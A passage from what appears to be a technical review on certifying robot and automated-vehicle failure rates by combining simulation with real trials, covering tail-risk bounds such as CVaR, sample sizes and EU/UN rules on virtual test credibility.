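### Estimating tail risk

These methods estimate averages. A failure rate is an average of scores that are 0 or 1, so SureSim can bound it. But if the guarantee has to hold for any simulator and the trials are random, no simulator can reduce the number of real trials needed to certify a very low failure rate.

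Suppose a simulator never fails and the robot fails in 5% of real scenes. If all the real trials succeed, the data look the same as for a perfect robot. Certifying a failure rate below 5% with 95% confidence therefore takes 59 real trials, as many as without simulation. Chen and Weng's method has the same limit, since each success multiplies the money bet against a success rate of 95% by at most $1/0.95$.

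*Sim2Val* and *X4Val* both leave tail measures to future work. However, Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *QuEst*, have already extended prediction-powered inference to value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk. Let $R_n(Y)$ be the risk computed from the real scores, $R_n(G)$ from their simulated copies and $R_N(G)$ from the additional simulations. Their estimate is

$$\hat R=R_n(Y)+\lambda\,\big[R_N(G)-R_n(G)\big],$$

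with $\lambda$ chosen to minimise the variance. In large samples, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the real scores alone.

Deng and colleagues tested the method on opinion polls, gene data, estimates of wealth and language models, but not on robots. Their intervals rely on a normal approximation for large samples. With 60 real trials, the conditional value-at-risk at 0.9 depends on only the six worst trials, so the approximation may be poor.

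SureSim can provide a bound for small samples, because for any fixed threshold $c$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(Z)\;\le\;c+\frac{\mathbb E\big[\max(Z-c,\,0)\big]}{1-\tau}.$$

The expectation is an average, so SureSim can bound it if the cost has a known ceiling. In the twenty invented runs of the car, two exceed a threshold of $c=-5$ centimetres, by 3 and 11 centimetres, so the average excess over all twenty is 0.7 centimetres. Dividing by 0.1 and adding $c$ gives 2 centimetres, which is exactly the conditional value-at-risk. But dividing by 0.1 multiplies any error in the average excess by ten.

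Combining simulations with real trials does not help with a fault that the simulator leaves out and that does not occur in the real trials. If a reflection causes a crash in 1% of runs, there is a 55% chance that 60 random trials will include no such crash.

Running more of the real trials in scenes that the simulator marks as difficult helps if real failures are concentrated there. Suppose 1% of real runs fail, all in the 10% of scenes marked as difficult. Putting half of the trials in those scenes, and weighting the results accordingly, reduces the variance of the estimated failure rate by 82%. If all the failures are in the other scenes, the same plan raises the variance by 80%.

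### Rules for automated vehicles

Regulators have to decide when to accept simulated tests as evidence. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. It includes a part on assessing the credibility of virtual toolchains, the simulation software that a manufacturer uses for validation.

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems. It requires manufacturers to use validated virtual test environments (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN News (2026) describes the credibility criteria for virtual tools as strict. A parallel proposal for a UN Global Technical Regulation requires tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

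The EU and UN rules require manufacturers to show that a simulation tool is accurate enough for its intended use, but they don't appear to set a numerical limit on the sim-to-real gap. A limit on the difference in average results would be a poor substitute for this requirement. For the robot that succeeds in 70% of real scenes, the simulator whose outcomes are unrelated to the real ones would pass a limit of five percentage points, while the one that agrees with them in 90% of scenes would fail.
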